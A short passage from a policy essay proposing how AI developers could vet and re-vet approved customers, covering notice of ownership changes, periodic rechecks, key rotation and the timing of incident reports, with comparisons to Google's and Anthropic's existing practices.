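The rule on sales may be the easiest to copy. If, a year after approval, the state fund raised its share of CareShield from 30% to 60%, a developer that had checked the owners only once might never find out. Google requires 30 days' notice and can make the company apply again, and the same rule would work just as well here.

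Regular rechecks would catch slower changes, such as a lapsed accreditation or a team whose members have all left. Anthropic already makes customers replace their digital keys every seven days, and Zeltser recommends short-lived credentials of this kind. But a new key proves only that the same customer still has access. Anthropic's guide gives no expiry date for the approval itself, although it allows Anthropic to review a customer's access if the company sees activity that breaks its policies.

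Incident reports need a compromise between prompt disclosure and security. An approved defender could reasonably report a stolen account or an unauthorized attack to the developer within the CAs' 72-hour deadline. But a public report that early might reveal an unfixed flaw or identify a hospital that was still vulnerable. The developer could publish the report once the repairs were complete, or by a fixed date at the latest, so that an embarrassed customer couldn't delay it indefinitely.
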